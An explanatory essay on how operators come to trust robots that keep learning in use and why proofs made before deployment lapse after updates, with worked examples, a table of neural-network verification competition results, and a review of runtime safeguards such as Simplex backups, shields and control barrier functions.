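# Trusting robots that learn on the job: operators' trust and the limits of formal verification

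## What a learning robot, a formal proof and trust are

A learning robot is one that keeps changing its behaviour through learning while it is in use. Engineers program and test a conventional industrial robot before delivering it, and it then behaves on the factory floor as it did in testing. With a learning robot, those tests become a less reliable guide over time, and the people who work beside it have to decide how far to depend on behaviour that may not have existed when anyone last checked. The subject combines robotics, formal methods (the part of computer science that proves mathematically what a program will do) and the psychology of how people come to trust machines.

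In a short project proposal, researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) describe a two-armed robot, Baxter, that shares a task with a person and has to adapt on the job as the task's environment changes. The task is "mixed-initiative", meaning that either partner can take the lead. The researchers write that such a robot's behaviour "cannot be formally verified in advance" and that trust becomes a critical issue for the person working with it. They proposed to build the control software that would let Baxter adapt, and then to study how the person's trust changes with transparency, meaning how much of the adaptation the person can see. The proposal contains no findings. Its claim about proof is a matter for mathematics and engineering, while its claim about trust needs experiments with people, and either could be true without the other.

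### Frozen, updated and learning robots

People use "a robot that learns" for three different arrangements. The simplest is a frozen model. Engineers train a neural network before delivery and it does not change in use, so there is only one version to assess. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this "learned AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

A developer can also collect data from robots in service, retrain the model elsewhere and send out a new version. The model stays fixed between updates. Somebody has to assess every new version, and the FAA points out that this work limits how often the developer can release updates.

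A robot may also learn while it works, which the FAA calls "learning AI". Such a robot has no finished version to approve, so the safety argument has to address the learning itself.

Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, give a clear example of learning while working. Their robot is a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They first trained a neural network in simulation to predict how the drone moves in response to its motor commands. A controller uses those predictions, a hundred times a second, to choose the next command. Then they attached a 350-gram load to the real drone, which raised its mass by 35% and made the predictions wrong. The onboard computer corrects the network during operation, but only a small part of it. For a layer with weights $W$, the corrected weights after round $i$ of learning are

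$$W_i = W + U \Sigma P_i V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a decomposition of the original $W$ that isolates its five strongest directions, and they stay fixed. Only $P_i$ changes. It is a five-by-five matrix whose entries all start at zero, so the network is exactly the one trained in the simulator until the first correction changes it. All the layers together have 100 adjustable numbers, about 1% of the network's weights.

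With the load attached, the adapting drone reached its reference height of one metre within about seven seconds. Without adaptation, the same drone stayed too low. Adaptation also reduced position error by 21% on a figure-of-eight course and 26% on a circle. The test covered only one drone and one kind of disturbance, and a motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position. The result is therefore good evidence that onboard learning can work, but weaker evidence about flight outdoors.

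A robot can adapt without learning in this sense. In the experiments of *MAVEN* (2026), also with a quadrotor, researchers stuck magnets to the drone between hovering flights, raising its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. The drone coped without retraining, through a "context encoder", a part of the network that summarises recent flight experience. The network is a frozen model because it will respond in the same way next month if given the same recent history. By contrast, the walking robot in *Tightly-Coupled LiDAR-IMU-Leg Odometry with Online Learned Leg Kinematics Incorporating Foot Tactile Information* (2025) retrained all 168 parameters of a small model of its own leg motion as terrain and load changed, though that model only helps the robot to estimate its own movement. An observer could easily guess wrong about which of the two robots was learning.

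Fleets of robots are harder to classify. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours on jobs such as restocking shelves and making tea. The robots sent their experience to a central computer, which sent a revised policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) back to all of them every 50 training steps. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the fleet grew to 96 robots, and individual robots could be running different versions at the same moment. The retraining happens off the robots, as with ordinary updates, but the system sends out new versions automatically, faster than any approval process could review them. During the run, it seems right to count the fleet as learning while working. If the developers then stop the learning, test the last version and ship it, the robots are again using a frozen model.

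### Why let a robot go on learning

The usual argument for learning on the job is that no training set covers all the places where robots will work. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed demonstrations miss the new objects, instructions and rare failures that robots meet once they are deployed across many shops and homes. On their four long tasks, human graders gave the policy an average score of 0.91 after learning in the fleet, compared with 0.79 for the same method without that stage. Some of the gain may come from about 60 robot-hours of extra data, which a developer could also have used for an ordinary update.

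Manufacturers change their processes too. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, quotes Adrien Gaidon, a co-founder of Walden Robotics, who argues that machines that cannot learn in deployment become a burden to a factory that wants to change. In Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), Reimagine Robotics says workers can show its robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot, without a specialist programmer. Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence of what they think customers want than of how well the robots learn.

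Another reason for robots to learn on the job is that no developer could put each user's habits into a training set. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) imagines a care robot that discovers that Sally, who is 96, becomes anxious in the evenings and resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. In the accompanying interview, Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that robots need to learn with the people they help. But she concedes that "we don't have control over the experiences it has and learns from", and wants humans to supervise what the robot takes in.

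Faults are another reason for a robot to learn on the job. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) restricted the joints of one front leg of a four-legged robot to 0.3 of their normal range, and in another test put five kilograms on its back. The robot fell without online adaptation; with it, the robot generally kept walking, though it occasionally failed in extreme settings. Faults are probably the weakest of these reasons for learning in the strict sense, because the *MAVEN* drone also coped with a loss of thrust without retraining. A frozen model with a memory may be enough where engineers can at least imagine the kind of fault in advance, but it is much less likely to be enough for Sally.

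### Proof, testing, validation and certification

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In one of the paper's examples, the system must stop at least ten feet away if it sees a pedestrian.

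A simple example shows what a proof of that would involve. Suppose a delivery robot travels at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate $a$. Its stopping distance is $vt + v^2/2a$. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 + 1 = 2 metres. Ten feet is about 3.05 metres, so the robot meets the requirement whenever it detects a stationary pedestrian at least 5.05 metres ahead. Slower robots need less room, so the proof covers every speed up to 2 metres per second, and therefore an infinite number of possible encounters.

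The proof covers only the model, however. The model leaves out a wet floor that halves the braking, a person who steps out of a doorway three metres away, and a camera that fails to register the person at all. Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems, engineers can only prove things about a model of this kind or must rely on testing instead. They add that even the pedestrian rule depends on how the robot perceives, what it decides and how it moves, and that a proof about any one of these does not easily carry over to the others.

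Engineers can also test the real robot, or a simulation of it, by putting it in front of a finite number of pedestrians and recording what happens. Testing can expose problems that the proof left out, such as a wet floor or a bad camera. But it gives no certainty about untried cases, and autonomous robots meet too many situations to test them all.

Validation means checking whether the requirement itself is right. A robot may be proven to always stop ten feet from people, but it will never get past anyone in a hospital corridor eight feet wide.

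Certification is a legal act, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. That body examines the assurance, meaning all the evidence that the risk is acceptable. Because this evidence may include tests, analysis and monitoring in service as well as proofs, a system can be certified without a formal proof.

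Learning makes each of these jobs harder. Fisher and colleagues say that when a system learns online, engineers are unsure what it will encounter and also what it will do, since it might have learnt new behaviours. Leahy and colleagues say verification then has to show that the system will keep behaving as intended while it evolves. Both groups describe a severe difficulty, which is a weaker claim than UNSW's "cannot".

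### Trust, reliance and calibration

Two definitions of trust dominate the research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, is about people in organisations and defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. With a robot, this means being willing to risk harm from what it does. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust and how it guides people's use of machines, treats trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Willingness is closer to a decision than an attitude is, and a questionnaire may measure one and miss the other.

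A robot's trustworthiness consists of the properties, such as reliability, that would justify trusting it. Reliance is what a person does, such as delegating a job to the robot, leaving it to work alone or accepting its advice. Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. A nurse may trust a lifting robot and still stand over it because hospital rules require supervision, and a short-staffed night shift may rely on a robot that nobody there trusts.

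Reliance can go wrong through misuse, which is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, or disuse, which is rejecting capabilities it has. Lee and See add that reliance is usually a matter of degree, so an operator may let the robot drive but keep a hand near the stop button. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe trust as calibrated when a person's perception of a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness.

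Trust is harder to calibrate when a robot keeps learning than when its model is frozen, because its reliability changes. On a phone-packaging task, the policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* improved from 79.2% success to 98.3%, or from 25 failures per 120 trials to 2. An operator who sensibly checked every box at first would be wasting most of that effort by the end unless someone told them about the improvement. The FAA warns that learning can also degrade performance. An operator who had grown used to the better performance and kept relying on the robot as before would then be misusing it.

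### Critical settings and teams

Fisher and colleagues count an action as safety-critical if its failure could result in loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. An action is mission-critical if its failure defeats the purpose of the operation, even if nobody is harmed. For example, a planetary rover that learns a bad driving habit and buries its wheels in sand ends its mission without hurting anyone. When a robot searches a collapsed building, the same action can be both safety-critical and mission-critical. Disuse is also dangerous there, because a crew that ignores a capable robot may reach survivors later.

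Such work often involves a team of people and robots, which differs from a person using a tool. Fisher and colleagues start with the example of a hammer, whose user controls it fully, understands why it works and knows the rules for using it. With more complex machines, people hand over control of some operations, and with a self-driving car they also hand over the job of obeying traffic rules. In a human-robot team, each side needs the other's work to reach a shared goal and has to adjust when the other does something new.

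The FAA objects to some of this vocabulary. It writes in its roadmap that AI "cannot be a copilot", treats AI as a tool and deliberately avoids speaking of trust in it. The agency worries that human-centred language blurs responsibility, which it assigns to the designer, and leads pilots to expect human-like malfunctions from a system that fails in quite different ways. This concern has some merit. When Nautilus asked who is to blame if a person and a collaborative robot get something wrong, Dey first assumed that the robot had failed to anticipate the person's needs, which leaves the designer out. But the person and the robot still depend on each other to do the work, whoever is accountable for it. If Baxter changes how it does its half of the task, the person doing the other half has to adapt.

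## Why a proof made before deployment does not cover what the robot learns later

The UNSW claim that nobody can formally verify a robot like Baxter in advance could rest on any of three obstacles. Verification may be impossible, however much computing power is available. It may be intractable, meaning that a method exists but could take far too long. Or it may be unsolved, meaning that nobody has found a good method yet. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to depend on a learning robot, because an intractable proof can become practical in a few years.

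### A proof about a controller that is no longer in use

Any formal proof about a robot needs three ingredients, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Call the controller $M$, the environment model $E$ and the requirement $R$. In a notation close to that of *Trustworthy AI* (2020), a successful proof establishes

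$$E, M \models R$$

which reads "in environment $E$, controller $M$ satisfies $R$".

Now let the robot learn. After it collects a batch of data $d_i$ in the field, an update rule $U$ turns the current controller into the next one:

$$M_{i+1} = U(M_i, d_i)$$

For the drone with the 350-gram load, $M_0$ used the network from the simulator, and $U$ was the procedure that corrected 100 of its numbers in flight. Engineers can prove before delivery that $M_0$ satisfies $R$. A month later the robot may be running $M_{40}$. The proof is still correct for $M_0$, but it does not show that $M_{40}$ satisfies $R$.

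A small example shows how long such a proof can stay useful. Suppose a wheeled robot follows a line on the floor, and $x$ is its distance from the line. Without any correction the error would grow by 20% at each step. The controller subtracts $k$ times the error, so

$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)\,x_t$$

The error shrinks only if $1.2 - k$ lies between −1 and 1, so $k$ must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. The engineers choose $k = 1$. Each step then leaves a fifth of the error, and they can prove that the robot approaches the line from any starting distance. If the robot later learns $k = 2.3$, the proof for $k = 1$ does not apply. The multiplier becomes −1.1, so the robot overshoots the line at every step and ends up 10% further away on the other side. An error of 1 centimetre grows to about 2.6 centimetres after ten steps.

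Suppose, though, that each update can move $k$ by at most 0.05. The nearer edge of the safe range is 0.2, which is 0.8 below the starting value. After 15 updates toward that edge, $k$ can be as low as 0.25, and the error still shrinks by 5% a step. The 16th update can bring $k$ to 0.2, where the error stops shrinking, and the 17th can make the error grow. The engineers can therefore extend their proof to the first 15 updates without knowing anything about the data, but not to the 16th. If $R$ is stricter and requires the error to at least halve at every step, $k$ has to stay between 0.7 and 1.7, and the guarantee lasts for only six updates.

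A robot may still be safe after its proof lapses, since $k$ might hover around 1 for years. Learning might even prevent a failure. If a heavy load changed the 1.2 in the equation to 2.1, a controller frozen at $k = 1$ would let the error grow by 10% a step, while a robot that had learned $k = 1.9$ would return to the line as quickly as before.

Proving each new version separately is not always enough either. Suppose a robot has a position error and a heading error. Version A of its controller removes the heading error but leaves a position error twice as large as the heading error was. Version B does the reverse. Either version on its own removes both errors within two steps. But a robot that keeps switching between them can turn a heading error of 1 into a position error of 2, then a heading error of 4, and so on without limit. This cannot happen with the line-following robot, because every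 $k$ inside the safe range shrinks its only error. Most robots have more than one error to control, so if they are updated frequently, they also need a proof that covers switching between versions.

Seshia and colleagues describe two ways to verify a system that learns. Engineers can account for its future changes when they first verify it, or they can repeat the verification while it operates. The first approach must allow for data that nobody has seen yet, and the second must be fast.

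### Nobody has the data yet

The engineers know the update rule completely because they wrote it, but they do not know what data the robot will learn from. A care robot's next controller depends, for example, on which song calms the person it cares for in the evening. No analysis of the robot before delivery can reveal that, because the information is not in the robot. The designers therefore cannot predict the exact controller it will have next month unless they already know what it will experience, and if they knew that, the robot would have little reason to learn.

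However, a proof does not usually need a prediction. The proof about stopping for pedestrians covered every speed up to 2 metres per second, so engineers did not need to know how fast the robot would be going. They can likewise treat future data as an unknown that might take any value. Suppose each update moves the line-follower's $k$ up or down by exactly 0.05. Fifteen updates allow $2^{15}$, or 32,768, different histories, but engineers do not have to check each one, because every history leaves $k$ between 0.25 and 1.75.

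That argument works only because no data can move $k$ by more than 0.05 at a time. If one bad batch could change $k$ by any amount, the guarantee might no longer hold after the first update. Future data may not look like past data. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, that the environments of autonomous systems can change abruptly and may contain adversaries. Somebody might feed a robot misleading experience on purpose. Engineers can limit the learning itself, but this rules out some useful lessons along with the harmful ones.

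### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

People who argue that nobody can verify advanced AI often rely on a result Henry Rice published in 1953. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, applies it to any Turing-complete AI, meaning one that could run any program given enough memory.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

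No checker can tell, for every possible control program, whether a robot will ever break its speed limit. If one existed, it could be applied to a controller that keeps the robot parked while it runs some other program, $Q$, and drives faster than the limit if $Q$ finishes. This robot breaks the limit only if $Q$ finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether $Q$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every $Q$, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of argument to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave acceptably.

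But to approve one robot, engineers do not need a checker that works for every program. For example, if a controller's final step reduces any speed command above 1 metre per second to exactly 1 metre per second, it is easy to prove that the controller never commands a higher speed, however complicated its earlier steps are. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems from parts and operations that already have proofs, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards.

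Some robot programs may be safe even though no one can prove it in a given system of logic, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. Engineers choose which robot to build, so they can reduce this problem by avoiding designs they cannot analyse.

The theorem also does not apply to many learning robots, because they are finite. Melo and colleagues note that a fixed-size network with $L$ bits of input has only $2^L$ possible inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. A learner of fixed size likewise has a finite number of possible settings. If the drone's 100 adjustable numbers take up 32 bits each, there are $2^{3200}$ settings, or about $10^{963}$. A complete check would eventually end, but no computer could carry it out case by case. Melo and colleagues warn that putting a network in a loop can remove the guarantee that its computation ends, and a learning robot is a loop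 of this kind. They acknowledge that the limited memory of real computers makes the question decidable in theory, but then object on grounds of computing time, since an answer that takes absurdly long is no use to an engineer.

Some researchers think Rice's theorem has been applied too broadly, even in claims about AI in general. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats such results as a limit on general procedures for open-ended use and accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. A universal checker is impossible, but Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that a proof about Baxter is impossible.

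### The cost of verifying a neural network

For one particular robot, computing time is a more practical obstacle. Many neural networks consist largely of simple units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Once we fix which units are "on" and which are "off", the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and checking a simple requirement is easy. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns.

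Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but no known method is quick in every case at finding a violation or ruling one out.

The researchers tested their program on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Because each ReLU can be on or off, a network has up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns, but the program could skip most of them by identifying many units that never switch for the inputs being checked. The program took 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, to prove a requirement about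 a distant, much slower aircraft for 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

In a different test, the program found an input for which one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would fix this. But retraining would also produce a new network, and none of the proofs about the old one would apply to it.

Nine years later, those ACAS Xu problems are close to routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within a time limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Testing every input would have been infeasible, since five 32-bit numbers have about $10^{48}$ combinations. Some of the improvement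 comes from modern graphics processors, but the methods are also much better. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on each layer's output and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose to give an answer.

The table gives its results on some of the other problems. Every question ends in a proof, a violation or no answer.

| What the tool checked | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Violation found |
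|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The VGG16 result covers only narrow questions, although it looks like the most impressive. Each question was whether small changes to the pixels of one image could change the label the network gave it. A proof of this covers only that image and slight variations of it, so it falls far short of proving that the network recognises pedestrians.

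The vision transformers were roughly 2,000 times smaller, yet the winning tool failed to answer 77 of the 200 questions about them. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. However, the test's designers had removed the images for which they could find violations, so a wrongly reported proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The organisers and participants chose the questions, so this is not a success rate for robots in general. Some questions were deliberately hard. One set of 60 included 18 that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. This time it settled 38 of the 60.

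For robotics, the first two rows of the table matter most, because they concern a controller together with a model of the motion it produces. The networks in those rows are tiny, and only two to six numbers describe the machine's state. The drone problem is similar to the line-following example but more complicated, since a proof would have to show that a measure of the drone's error keeps falling. The learning drone of Altawaitan and Atanasov has a network of roughly 10,000 weights. A network of that size no longer seems out of reach, but a proof would also have to cover the controller that uses the network's predictions and the rule that changes those predictions.

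If engineers want to repeat the proof after every update, it has to finish before the robot uses that update. Engineers who release a new version once a month can easily wait two days for a result. The drone chooses 200 commands in two seconds, so even a proof as fast as the best ACAS Xu ones could finish too late to check a correction before the drone acted on it. It might be better for one proof to cover many versions. Ladner and colleagues list a tool, NNV, that can also analyse small changes to a network's weights. This resembles proving that the line-following robot is stable for a whole range of $k$, although the competition did not test whether such analysis can keep up with a robot's learning.

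Verifying a neural network is therefore intractable in the worst case, but often practical when the network is small or the question is narrow. The range of practical cases will probably keep growing. The competition's second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding system. Better tools will not make every case easy, however, and engineers will still need to know what to prove.

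### Missing requirements and models of the world

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that engineers usually make in proofs about moving machines. Their own example is a car that approaches a stop sign. Every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the controller chooses to brake at rate $b$ or accelerate at rate $A$. If the car is travelling at speed $v$ and the sign is a distance $m - x$ ahead, the controller may accelerate only when

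$$2b(m - x) \geq v^2 + (A + b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v)$$

The last term allows for the worst case, in which the car speeds up for $\varepsilon$ seconds before it can brake. For example, if a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and makes a decision every half second, it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away. With this rule, Fulton and colleagues' method can prove that the car never passes the sign, however many decisions it makes.

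The delivery robot's proof about pedestrians also relied on two of these assumptions, that the controller knows where the sign is and that the designer has an accurate enough model of how the machine moves. If the car's brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, and it accelerates when the sign is 17.35 metres away, it will stop about 3 metres past the sign, whether its controller is frozen or still learning.

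The proof also assumes that the designer knows how every agent in the scene, including the robot, makes decisions. The model does not have to specify which action an agent will choose, but it must include every action the agent could take. This assumption is especially doubtful for a robot that learns, because it may pick up an action its designer never listed.

Engineers can try to protect themselves with an environment model that allows more behaviour than will ever happen. Seshia and colleagues say this has worked well for conventional software, but they expect it to produce too many false alarms in city traffic. If a model allows pedestrians to do anything, one of them can always dive under a wheel, so no moving car will pass verification. They add that even listing everything that matters in rush-hour traffic may be impossible. Leahy and colleagues go further and call modelling the unknown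 parts of an environment "inherently impossible". Engineers therefore cannot build a complete model of an open street or a family home, whether or not the robot learns.

The requirement can be just as hard to write down as the environment model. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a car that tells people from other objects. There is no formula for what a person looks like. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing such specifications extremely difficult, if not impossible. Both suggest stating a requirement for the whole machine instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object. That requirement needs no definition of a person, although the car still has to detect people.

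A minimum distance works less well as a requirement when people want a robot to be considerate or sensible. Leahy and colleagues point out that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that this is very hard to turn into precise requirements for a machine. Written standards do not solve the problem either, since Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that engineers could not yet translate them into formal specifications for software tools to check. "Do not upset Sally" is a good instruction to a human carer, but nobody could specify its precise meaning for a care robot before delivery, because that meaning depends on facts about Sally that the robot is supposed to discover.

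Most of these problems are unsolved rather than impossible, and Fulton and colleagues think pessimism is premature. They propose that a robot should compare its predictions with what happens. When the two disagree, it should work out why, build a better model and construct a new controller with a new proof. In exploratory experiments with the video game *Road Runner*, a program that learned the effects of its own actions produced better safety constraints than its designers had supplied. A video game is much simpler than a street, so this is only early evidence that the approach could work for a robot.

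Leahy and colleagues want a robot to assess whether learning has weakened its original verification, and to warn its users if so. They also consider having the robot redo the verification itself, but admit that the component doing this would then need to be verified too.

### What nobody can predict and what engineers might still prove

The UNSW researchers are right if "behaviour" means the particular things Baxter will learn to do. Nobody can know in advance how high it will hold a part after a month with one partner, or how long it will wait for that person to take it. Both depend on events that have not happened yet, so faster computers would not help. Nobody can prove without further assumptions that Baxter will suit its partner as well next month as it does today, because that also depends on what the two of them do in the meantime.

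Other requirements do not depend on these details. Before delivery, engineers might prove that Baxter's arms never receive a command above a certain speed, if a fixed piece of software checks every command after the learned part produces it. They might also prove that an error keeps shrinking for every setting the update rule can reach, or at least for the first 15 updates. These proofs would still depend on the environment model, and for a large network they could require too much computation. Proofs about a frozen model have the same limits, but learning adds uncertainty about which controller the robot will be using.

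Nobody can predict exactly what a robot will do after it learns from new experience. Engineers may still be able to prove in advance that its behaviour will stay within certain bounds, if they can state those bounds precisely, know how far learning can change the controller, and have a model of the world that holds where the robot works.

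## What can be proved in advance by limiting what the robot may do

If engineers can prove that a property holds for everything a robot could learn, they do not have to predict what it will learn. For the line-following robot, they can add a line of code after the update rule that raises any $k$ below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowers any $k$ above 2.0 to 2.0. The multiplier $1.2 - k$ then always lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so the error shrinks by at least 20% at every step, whatever the data. After ten steps, at most 11% of the original error is left. This guarantee holds beyond 15 updates, even if $k$ changes at every step.

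The guarantee still depends on the 1.2. Suppose a heavier load turns the 1.2 into 1.9. With $k = 0.4$ the multiplier is now 1.5, so the error grows by half at every step, even though $k$ is still within its permitted range. Engineers who expect such loads can keep the 20% guarantee for every value from 1.2 to 1.9 by confining $k$ to between 1.1 and 2.0, but this leaves the robot little more than half of the original range to learn in. If the value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3, no single $k$ would keep the guarantee at both ends.

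Limiting $k$ is easy because it is one number with an obvious meaning. A neural network can have thousands of weights, and engineers rarely know which combinations are safe. Most methods therefore leave the network's learning unrestricted and limit the robot's actions instead.

### Backup controllers, shields and barriers

One way to limit what a learning robot may do is to give it a second controller that engineers can verify. In the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, the learned controller runs the robot most of the time. A monitor watches the robot's state and switches to a simple, verified backup before the robot reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This is a form of runtime assurance, which researchers have since applied to flight control and spacecraft.

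Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. They estimated the set of positions and speeds from which the backup could rebalance the rod. They summarised the rod's state as a number, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of that set. When the number reaches 1, the backup takes over. The neural network gets control back only when the number has fallen below 0.1, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

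This rule doesn't refer to the network, so the same argument would cover a network that changed every night. But one bad command could carry the rod past the edge between two checks. For a strict guarantee, the monitor has to predict the result of each command before letting it through. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also checked the estimate by sampling, which they acknowledge cannot give an absolute guarantee.

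The backup should not be a copy of the learned controller, because copies share design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to pair different algorithms. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A wheeled robot can stop and a quadrotor can hover, but an aeroplane can do neither in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly it.

A shield restricts individual actions. In one version of the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision. The stop-sign rule, which limits when the car may accelerate, can serve as a shield. Within that limit, the car can learn to drive smoothly or save fuel. The guarantee does not depend on how much the car has learned, so it also covers early training, when a learner tries many poor actions.

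Control barrier functions do something similar for robots whose actions vary continuously. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. They then require every action $u$ to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The inequality lets the robot reduce its safety margin, but the maximum rate of reduction falls as the margin gets smaller. The margin can never fall below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h(0)$ is its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

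For example, suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall in metres, engineers can choose $h = d - 0.5$. Driving towards the wall at speed $u$ reduces $h$ at rate $u$, so the inequality becomes $u \leq \alpha(d - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. If the learned controller outputs a higher speed, a filter replaces it with the closest speed that satisfies the inequality.

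The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how hard the robot can brake. Slowing down along this limit from 2 metres per second requires braking of 2 metres per second squared if $\alpha = 1$, but 6 metres per second squared if $\alpha = 3$. A robot that cannot brake that hard would exceed the limit even if its filter was working correctly. Engineers can avoid this by including the robot's speed in $h$, but they then need to know how well it brakes.

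Two controllers can each be safe alone but unsafe when the robot switches between them. Barrier functions also solve this problem. If every version of the controller has to satisfy the inequality for the same $h$, the safety margin is protected however often the robot changes version. Finding a suitable $h$ for a complicated machine is difficult. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate which actions are safe. This can work well in practice, but it doesn't provide a proof of safety.

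### When the world stops matching the model

All these guarantees assume that the machine moves as its model predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a monitor to check this assumption after each action by comparing what happened with what the model allows. If they match, the robot may choose only among actions that the proof covers. If they don't, the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer those actions, so the robot may try others.

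The line-following robot could run the same check. With $k = 0.4$ and an error of 1 centimetre, its model predicts an error of 0.8 centimetres at the next step. Under the heavier load the error is 1.5 centimetres, so the monitor can detect the mismatch after one step, but by then the robot has already moved the wrong way.

Fulton and Platzer proved that their method of restricting a robot's actions keeps the robot safe, both during and after learning, as long as the model is accurate. They also tested the method on a simulated car that learned to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, the car never crashed in tests from 12,848 starting positions where a crash was avoidable. A car that learned without the restrictions crashed from 10,492 of them. When the researchers made the simulation depart from the model by randomly shifting the car's position in 5% of steps, the restricted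 car crashed from five starting positions.

Five crashes is a good result, but it is no longer guaranteed by a proof. Once the model fails, letting the robot try any action is risky, and it would probably be better to stop the robot if a person is nearby.

Engineers can also prepare for conditions they know only roughly. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, designed shields that become less strict as the robot measures those conditions. For example, a train might be travelling at 20 metres per second. If the engineers can be sure only that its brakes will slow it by at least 0.4 metres per second squared, the shield has to allow 500 metres for stopping. If the train later measures at least 0.8, 250 metres is enough. Before delivery, the engineers write a single proof that covers every value the train might measure.

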